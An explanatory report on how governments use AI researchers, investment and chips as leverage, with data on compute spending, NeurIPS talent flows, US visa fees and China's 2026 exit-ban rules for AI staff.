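# Talent, investment and chips as sources of leverage in AI geopolitics

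## Why people, money and chips matter when models can be downloaded

Governments try to influence artificial intelligence (AI) in other countries mainly through the people who build AI models, the money that pays for them and the chips that train and run them. A government has leverage when it can change what others do by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold something they need. The United States and China use this leverage on each other, and both court third countries that have capital, electricity or room for data centres.

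The models themselves are harder to control. Since 2023 Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have published many models that anyone can download. Most of the capable ones are now Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A government can't recall a model once thousands of people have copies, but it can still grant or refuse access to the hardware needed to run it and the means to build the next one.

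### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, software processes enormous amounts of text and other material and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the material well. Developers then refine the model with further training, which usually takes less computation.

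*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms include the model's design and training method. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in operations. People produce all three and run the training, and they can sometimes contribute a great deal without extra hardware. The inventors of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers.

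Compute comes from accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend that are built for the arithmetic AI models need. Developers link tens of thousands of them in data centres, which use so much electricity that it has to be planned for years ahead. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and forecasts a low double-digit number of gigawatts for 2027.

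All this takes more capital each year. From 2010 to 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Spending has kept rising since. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, an American developer, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

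Epoch AI has also broken down the 2025 accounts of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The Chinese companies' figures come from stock market filings, while Anthropic's are based on press reports and are less certain.

| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
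| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Compute took more than half of the money at each company. All three also spent far more than they earned, from about twice as much at Anthropic to more than eleven times as much at Z.ai. They relied on outside investors to cover the gap, which makes investment a possible lever. Staff appear to cost much less than chips, but accounts of this kind can understate staff costs because AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares. For an earlier group of models, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put research staff at 29 to 49 per cent of development cost with shares included, and at 19 to 33 per cent without them. Energy was only 2 to 7 per cent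 of the cost without shares, but a developer can't run its chips without a grid connection.

Inference means running a finished model for its users. One answer takes a minute fraction of the compute that training took, and a single copy of a frontier model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of people takes many thousands. According to the 2024 study of compute, most AI computing worldwide already went to inference. The developers in the table spent more on research and development than on inference, and most of that goes on experiments rather than the final run that produces the released model. A country short of AI chips may therefore be unable to develop a model, or may develop one but be unable to offer it to many users.

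### What copies freely and what does not

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from full open source, where the developer also releases the training data and code. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, keeps the parameters and offers access only through an online service, so it can turn a customer away or shut down an account. A developer that publishes the parameters gives up that power over anyone who has a copy.

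Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Published weights are neither. A laboratory in Jakarta that downloads a Chinese model takes nothing from a laboratory in São Paulo, and each further copy costs almost nothing to make. The same is true of scientific papers. In the 1970s, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

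Unlike a downloadable model, an accelerator working on one customer's job can't work on another's at the same time, and whoever possesses it can disconnect everyone else. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed. A salary goes to only one person, and an engineer can't spend the same day on two competitors' training runs.

Engineers' time is scarce, but part of what they know spreads through conversation and job changes, and is then no scarcer than a published paper. Governments also find talent much harder to measure than hardware, and in countries that respect civil liberties they have fewer legitimate ways to direct it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions visas and education subsidies as the main exceptions.

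Downloadable models are also not equally useful to everyone. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips fit for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A ministry in the Compute Desert has little use for a downloaded frontier model until it can buy or rent the hardware to run it.

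This suggests that as open models spread, leverage shifts from the models to the inputs that stay scarce. Several recent papers support this idea. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that American export controls get their force from restricting hardware, and finds that they leave Chinese open-weight models free to compete worldwide.

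The size of the effect depends on how good open-weight models are. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, and in October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months. If a model half a year behind is good enough for most purposes, refusing someone access to the newest closed model achieves little. It could also weaken the other levers, since a country satisfied with the models it can download has less need for the researchers and training chips to make its own. Whether the thesis holds therefore depends on how much of a developer's ability others can get by downloading its models' weights.

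### How scarcity becomes leverage

Many things are scarce without giving any government power over another. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the most influential account of how that power arises. Finance, communication and manufacturing run through networks, and newcomers tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up with most of the traffic. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange payments, linked roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted to make messages cheaper and safer, and did not intend to build a tool of coercion.

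A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the general idea as exploiting a position in a network for "a bargaining advantage over others". To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies capable of using it. The United States and its allies had both in bank messaging, so they could watch and exclude others as long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could collect enormous amounts of information, but it had no institutions for ordering American companies to cut another country off.

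AI chips fit this account closely. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and a small number of companies dominate their design and the production of the machines that print them. A few governments acting together can therefore restrict nearly the whole supply. Investment fits less well, because a company that loses one group of investors may find another. Researchers hardly fit at all, because they don't pass through any central exchange. A government influences where they work by deciding who may enter the country and, if its laws allow, who may leave.

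Farrell and Newman also expected the targets to try to reduce their dependence. When the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers and the case for building its own capacity. Another limit is that a market with many sellers, such as oil, has no single point of control. Farrell's later essay *The Weaponized World Economy* describes other powers, as well as the United States, holding chokepoints.

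Governments use leverage over AI in four ways, and only the first is a chokepoint in the strict sense.

Denial means keeping an input from a rival. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how, from October 2022, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. China has comparable leverage through rare earths, metals that many high-technology products require. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) describes the contest of 2025 as a confrontation over such chokepoints and expects the American chip controls to outlast China's rare earth controls.

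Holding an input in place means stopping it from leaving. China has restricted foreign travel by some of its AI researchers, which keeps their know-how at home but may also discourage other researchers from building their careers there.

Attracting an input means drawing it away from others by offering better terms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American pay is about double even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI guesses that this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. The companies pay these salaries, and the government's role is mostly to grant or refuse visas.

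A country can supply an input, such as chips, on the condition that the recipient acts in certain ways. The United States has offered AI chips to Gulf states in return for investment and safeguards to keep the chips from reaching China. Such an offer works only while the recipient has no equally good supplier elsewhere, so it depends on the supplier's ability to deny the recipient access to the input.

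### The governments and the companies

The United States has the strongest closed models and far more compute than its rivals. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. China has a deep pool of researchers and the leading open-weight models, but too few advanced chips and much less revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have money and energy and want accelerators. Malaysia and some of its neighbours host data centres where foreign companies, including Chinese ones, can rent computing power remotely. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) looks at the US-China rivalry from that region, where it extends to data centres and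 power grids as well as models.

The companies have interests of their own. Nvidia sells more chips as models spread, whoever makes them, and loses customers because of export controls. In August 2026 it was paying $6 billion to license the start-up Poolside's technology and build an open-weight model to compete with the Chinese ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the project was about American leadership. *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026) quotes a Chinese analyst in the state-run *Global Times* who saw it as a chipmaker enlarging its market, which is compatible with Huang's account.

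Chinese start-ups publish weights to attract attention, investors and recruits. They also do it because they have too few chips to serve a large public while training the next model, and users who download a model run it on their own hardware. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping endorsed openness but also called for security and control, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals. A company may also change course before its government does. By April 2026 Alibaba, whose open Qwen models had been adopted by developers around the world, was already showing signs of keeping more of its work closed.

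## Where AI researchers train, work and stay

No government keeps a register of AI researchers, so estimates of where they live and work usually start from conference author lists. Most analysts use NeurIPS, an annual machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. For each accepted paper, they look up where its authors earned their first degrees, went to graduate school and now work. They use the country of the first degree as a rough proxy for nationality.

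### Counting researchers

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the best-known version of this method. MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, drew a random sample of 186 papers from the 2022 conference and traced the careers of their 867 authors through LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. An earlier round covered 675 authors from 2019. Both samples have a margin of error of seven percentage points, which is wider for smaller groups, such as foreign students who took jobs in the United States.

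The newest count, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), is much larger. It uses the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the platform through which NeurIPS receives papers. According to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026), the 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of them from first degree to current employer. A sample that large has almost no sampling error, but it leaves out more than half of the authors, and its size doesn't correct for bias if people who complete their profiles differ from those who don't.

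Conference counts also miss researchers who don't publish. Someone at OpenAI or Anthropic can spend years on a model whose design the company keeps secret, and never appear in the data. DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories tend to release papers along with their model weights. Part of the apparent American decline may therefore reflect American companies publishing less. The ranking of workplaces is consistent with this explanation. Google came first in 2022, but three universities, Peking, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST, lead the list for 2025.

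Other methods have different gaps. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed the affiliations on every paper at NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. Affiliations show where the research happens, but not where the researchers came from. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from Stanford's SCCEI, covers 1.2 million scholars in the natural sciences between 2003 and 2022. It infers ethnicity from names and counts as a returnee any scientist with a Chinese name who moves from a foreign institution to one in China, which would include an American of Chinese descent who takes a job in Shanghai.

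### The shift towards China

The table compares the three NeurIPS counts. The 2019 figures come from the first MacroPolo sample, as reported in Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). For 2022, MacroPolo and Carnegie give slightly different shares, so the table shows a range. The 2022 and 2025 figures in the last row come from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news article about the Carnegie study.

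| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The rise in China's share of the whole field is far larger than the margin of error, and it has two causes of about equal size. Between 2022 and 2025, China's universities came to supply more of the world's top researchers, and a larger proportion of those graduates worked in China. If that proportion had stayed at 57 per cent, the extra graduates would have raised China's share by about six percentage points. The higher proportion added about seven more.

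China recruits few AI researchers from abroad. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved in the opposite direction. China has become much better at keeping its own graduates, while the United States still draws people from all over the world.

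The United States kept 89 per cent of its own researchers in 2025, while Europe kept 60 per cent. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top ranks of workplaces, and two Singaporean universities entered the top 20. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) had already found researchers becoming less mobile everywhere. The share working outside their home country fell from 55 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022. Nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample had stayed in India.

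### How the United States can keep researchers and still lose ground

A stay rate is the share of foreign-born researchers who still work in the host country a given number of years after training or arriving there. The rate for Chinese researchers in the United States has long been very high. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates at US universities through 2018 stayed in the country for at least five years.

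Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether Chinese AI researchers had stayed in the United States despite the political tension since 2019. In 2025 they looked up the 100 researchers in the 2019 MacroPolo sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The group is small, so allowing for chance, the true stay rate could be anywhere between about 79 and 92 per cent, but even the lower figure would not be a mass departure.

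The follow-up leaves out researchers who never came to the United States, and the country has lost ground among them. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts the American share of surveyed NeurIPS authors at 46.4 per cent in 2022 and 34.2 per cent in 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 per cent of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and Carnegie found that this share had since risen by four percentage points.

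| Per 1,000 authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a first degree from China | 460 | 570 |
| … and work in China | 262 | 393 |
| … and work in the United States | 176 | 144 |
| … and would remain in the United States after six years, at a stay rate of 87% | 153 | 125 |

With the same stay rate, the United States ends up with 125 Chinese-trained researchers per 1,000, compared with 153 in 2022. Even if all 144 in the 2025 group stayed for good, there would still be fewer than in 2022. The fall among recent graduates is probably steeper than the table shows, because each year's authors include people who settled in the United States long ago.

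The United States is getting a smaller share of Chinese-trained authors, but the number working there has probably gone up, because NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. American laboratories also depend on these authors more than before.

A few departures can matter if the right people leave. Of the ten who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took senior posts at technology giants and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Apple wanted to hire him, but he told his supervisor he would always regret not trying to start a company. His company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models. Reviewers ranked Kimi K3, released in July 2026, alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

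Press reports concentrate on people like Yang. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China, and *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (South China Morning Post, 2026) names ten people from across the sciences who moved in the first half of the year. Such lists show who is leaving, but they can't show whether leaving has become more common because they don't include the number who stayed.

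### The people behind DeepSeek

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Stanford researchers Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, for the careers of the 223 people credited on the first five papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year.

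In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two papers and brought the total to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, and 80 had some American affiliation. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70 per cent ended up in China.

Some details in the 2025 study are doubtful because the catalogue links papers to people largely by name, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The study places some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at a pharmaceutical company. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. Such mistakes tend to add false foreign affiliations, so the share of staff who never left China is probably higher than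 the study reports. DeepSeek's author lists also include data annotators and compliance staff, who are not researchers in the usual sense.

The conclusion about retention, that American institutions train researchers who then leave, is weaker than the one about training. The sample is drawn from DeepSeek's papers, so it includes only people who went to work for DeepSeek, and nearly all of its staff are in China. Someone who studied in California and joined Google could not have entered the sample. The result is compatible with the 87 per cent stay rate, because a sample drawn from a Chinese company will include those who went back, however few they are.

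The study shows that a Chinese laboratory can reach the frontier with a team trained mostly in China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and asserts that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI. That is true of most DeepSeek staff, but Yang's career shows that it is not true of every leading company. American visa policy can affect only people who want to study or work in the United States, so it has no effect on a Tsinghua graduate who is content to work in Beijing.

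### What American visas offer in late 2026

Most foreign researchers enter the American system as students. After graduating, they can work temporarily under Optional Practical Training, which has given science and engineering graduates up to three years. An employer may then sponsor them for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The government can refuse them at each stage.

Students from China have faced growing uncertainty at the first stage. Sheehan and Zhuang trace it to 2018, when new limits and long delays in renewing visas left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees. A proclamation that President Trump signed in 2020 bars graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of putting civilian research to military use. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively",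 but in August Trump spoke of welcoming 600,000 of them. By August 2026 the State Department had revoked more than 175,000 visas of all kinds and nationalities since Trump returned to office, according to Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency.

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for people hired from outside the country. A company could still hire a foreign graduate of an American university without paying it. Reuters' *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* (2026) reports that only about 70 employers had paid the fee, for 85 applications. In June 2026 a federal judge in Boston ruled the fee illegal and stopped the government from collecting it.

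On 24 August the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a replacement fee of $103,265, saying it would help cover the cost of running the immigration system. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would apply the fee to every petition under the annual cap of 85,000, including those for people with advanced American degrees, so it would reach the graduates whom the first fee had spared. Universities and many non-profit and government research bodies fall outside the cap and would not pay it. The public had 30 days to comment, and Reuters expected that DHS could finish the rule by the end of the year. It was still a proposal in late September.

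The fee would be a minor expense for the largest AI companies. An H-1B lasts three to six years, so the fee works out at $17,000 to $34,000 a year, or 5 to 10 per cent of a junior researcher's estimated pay at OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be a much greater burden for a start-up that pays mostly in shares, and the start-up may have to pay the whole sum before the new employee starts work. Researchers also have to weigh the risk that the rules will change again while they are in the country. If they can't visit their parents for fear of being refused re-entry, a high salary won't fully compensate them.

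### What other countries offer

China, by contrast, introduced the K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who don't need an employer to invite them. It adds to research grants and recruitment programmes dating back to the Thousand Talents Plan of 2008, which paid scientists abroad, many of them Chinese, to take posts in China. Judging by the 30-to-one ratio, these efforts have so far brought in few foreign AI researchers. A visa can't remove the difficulty of working in Chinese or of moving a family to a country where few foreigners settle.

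Several American allies have tried to recruit scientists whom the US government has unsettled. In May 2025 the European Commission announced €500 million for its "Choose Europe" programme. Britain followed in June with a £54 million fund to bring in research teams. Its existing Global Talent visa does not require a job offer. In its 2025 budget, Canada set aside up to C$1.7 billion over 13 years to recruit more than 1,000 researchers and promised a faster immigration route for holders of American H-1B visas. The United Arab Emirates grants scientists ten-year "golden visas", and its Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives its students full scholarships.

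It is too early to see the effect of the European, British and Canadian programmes in the data, since most of the NeurIPS 2025 papers were already under review when the programmes began. They may succeed in recruiting academics who have lost an American grant or visa. They are unlikely to attract many people from the leading companies, since Anthropic alone spent far more on staff in 2025 than the programmes together will spend over several years.

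### Pay, chips and colleagues

None of the counts includes researchers' reasons for moving, so how much each motive mattered can only be inferred, with some help from the timing of the moves.

American companies pay much better than Chinese ones, and the most sought-after researchers earn far more than their colleagues. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to senior people at its rivals. A column on Magzter, a digital newsstand, notes that eight of the first 12 recruits to Meta's new "superintelligence" team had graduated from universities in mainland China. American laboratories also have many more chips than Chinese ones, so a researcher there can test more ideas in a year.

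Both advantages help explain why so many researchers already in the United States stayed. They can't explain the shift between 2022 and 2025, because the United States had both throughout, and its export controls were making it harder for Chinese laboratories to get chips. Some other factor must have grown strong enough to outweigh them.

The most likely reason more AI researchers now work in China is the quality of the work available there. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years before 2025, China had few places to do frontier research. By 2025 it had several, where researchers could work with capable colleagues without having to live in a second language. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma calls the Chinese industry "formidable" and describes the shift as a mixture of push and pull. Stan reports that Chinese companies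 have also begun giving engineers shares to keep them, which narrows the pay gap for anyone who joins a successful company early. China's restrictions on foreign travel by some AI staff may keep a few more there, though they affect far fewer people than the job market does.

Immigration policy can keep researchers out of a country's laboratories, but it can't easily make those laboratories exciting places to work. American visa rules are therefore a stronger tool for turning researchers away than for bringing them in. The main advantages the United States offers researchers belong to its companies and universities.

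### Screening Chinese researchers

Advocates of screening point out that some of the people American universities train will later work for a rival. Yang wrote widely cited papers at Carnegie Mellon before he founded one of China's strongest AI companies. Advocates also point to theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with companies in China. They add that a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence services, so even a researcher with no wish to spy could come under pressure, especially one with relatives in China.

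These are different problems, and border screening handles both poorly. Ding began copying files about three years after he joined Google, and an immigration officer would have found nothing when he was hired. Restricting who could open which files and monitoring large transfers would have been more useful. Yang broke no law, and no interview could have revealed what he would do years later. The only sure way to keep someone like Yang from learning in Pittsburgh is to admit hardly anyone from China, which would also shut out the large majority who stay.

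Critics of screening reply that suspicion itself drives people away. From 2018, American prosecutors brought a series of prominent cases against Chinese researchers, and many collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the government had racially profiled them. Several engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officials had seized and searched their devices or those of people they knew. Other studies found that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States rose sharply in these years across many disciplines.

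For AI, the evidence supports only part of this reply. Of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 stayed through the whole period, so suspicion did not drive most of them away. It is more likely to have deterred people who had yet to come, and the falling American share of Chinese graduates is consistent with that. But nobody has separated the effect of suspicion from other changes in the same years, when the pandemic closed borders, flights between the two countries remained below a third of their earlier number, and Chinese companies were offering better jobs.

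A broad restriction on Chinese researchers would cut into the main foreign source of the talent that keeps the United States ahead, since around four in ten top researchers at American institutions now hold a first degree from China. According to another article from the Hoover Institution, it could also speed up China's own training of researchers. Narrow measures, such as checks on applicants from military-linked laboratories and tighter control of sensitive files, put much less at risk. Ma would go further and repeal the restrictions on Chinese graduate students that date from Trump's first term. That would probably bring more of them to American universities, but many would still choose China, where jobs are now good enough to keep most graduates at home.

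## China's restrictions on AI staff leaving the country

China keeps some of its AI staff in the country in two ways. In July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published general rules on leaving and entering the country. Government agencies also require some senior people at private AI companies to get approval before they travel abroad, but the agencies have published nothing about this practice. Almost everything known about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

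### The rules in force since 15 September 2026

Premier Li Qiang signed the rules as State Council Order No. 841. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced them on 31 July, and they took effect on 15 September. Much of the order concerns travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that arrange travel documents. Article 4 gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving. The table is based on the Chinese text, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints beside an English translation.

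| What the person did | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Got travel documents by fraud or crossed the border illegally, and received administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
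| Broke rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit given |

The third ground, the one that matters for AI, applies only if the person has broken a rule and the breach may endanger security. In the Chinese text, the possible danger must come from the breach, although Asia Times (2026) lists it as a separate ground. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities can't stop someone from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer.

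The clause still gives officials wide discretion, because they can impose a ban before any harm occurs and leave it open-ended. The underlying rules may also be easy to break. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether a conversation abroad, remote access to a system or a laptop in someone's luggage could count as a transfer of controlled technology. China's catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques, such as recommendation algorithms, since 2020. New rules on overseas investment took effect on 1 July 2026 and, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, restrict sending technical staff across borders. A founder who moved an engineering team to Singapore could break those rules and then face an exit ban under Order 841.

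Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. It may skip this step if telling the person could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. The third ground for a ban is itself about security, so this exception could cover many cases that involve technology. Some people may therefore not learn of a ban until they reach passport control.

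Order 841 mostly clarifies an existing power. The exit and entry law of 2012 already let State Council departments use national security grounds to stop citizens from leaving. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, describes the order as giving such bans a clear legal basis. The note also points out that foreigners are not exempt. Article 4 of the order covers only Chinese citizens, but the 2012 law lets the authorities hold back foreigners who are criminal suspects or whose departure another law or regulation forbids. This might include a foreign employee who broke the export rules.

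The government presents the rules as a response to crime. A question-and-answer text that Zhitongcaijing (2026) published on the day of the announcement names illegal technology transfer by people who have gone abroad as one of the problems. The Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, said the rules were not aimed at ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the authorities can easily adjust what counts as a security offence, and that outsiders will learn how they use the power only from actual cases.

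Press reports from September 2026 do not name anyone whom a ministry had stopped under the technology clause. In the closest known case, which predates the rules, the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving China in March 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that the ban covered two of the company's co-founders. Manus had already moved to Singapore, but the authorities could still impose the ban because the founders were in China at the time.

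### Prior approval at private companies

For years, China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state-owned companies. It extended these restrictions to private AI companies more recently, apparently in steps. At first, some engineers had to report their trips but did not need permission. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not forbidden it.

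ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report from 26 May, describes a stricter system in which some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before any trip abroad. Agencies chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and neither the two companies nor the industry ministry responded to its questions. Ghosh (2026) noted the same day, in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

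The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also reports that researchers must hand their passports to their employers. The Bloomberg text describes that practice only at state-owned companies and among Communist Party officials, so the claim about private AI companies is unconfirmed.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement had spread to the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies. They need permission even for a short trip, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already informed several people. 黃's Taiwanese account of the report, *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), adds that the requirement is not a complete ban on travel, and that nobody outside the government knows whether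 it covers the families of everyone on the list. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

One account that doesn't depend on Bloomberg comes from an executive at a well-known Chinese maker of AI chips. The executive told Sing Tao Daily (*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026) that employees with access to secrets, including the executive, had been under travel restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. The executive's spouse and children could still travel, and the children could apply to study abroad. This source is also anonymous, but has first-hand experience. If the account is right, controls at some chip companies began years before the 2026 reports, and the rule that relatives need approval to go abroad did not apply everywhere at the end of September.

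The reports are also plausible because China has tried similar measures in the rare earth industry. Asia Times describes pilot schemes that bar key staff from working for similar companies abroad for three years after they leave a job, and require their relatives to apply well before going overseas. Employees in important posts must tell the Party organisation if their children plan to study abroad. The schemes began after Chinese state media reported in June 2025 that many senior managers had resigned. One prosecution suggests why officials take an interest in families. A court jailed a rare earth manager for eleven and a half years for leaking secrets, and the roughly $510,000 he had received paid for his wife and daughter to live overseas.

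The approval system has no visible basis in Order 841. Song and Guan find no new exit-approval regime in it, and Article 4 does not mention relatives. Writing about public officials, they distinguish an employer's internal permission from a formal exit ban, and border officers enforce only the ban. If the same holds for AI staff, a researcher who left for a conference without permission might get through the airport but face trouble at work afterwards. The researcher would also have no written decision to appeal, whereas Article 6 normally guarantees one to a person under a formal ban.

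### What a departing engineer takes along

Tacit knowledge is know-how that moves with people and is not contained in papers, code or weights. In a classic 1974 study of laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser, the sociologist Harry Collins found that none had succeeded from published articles alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

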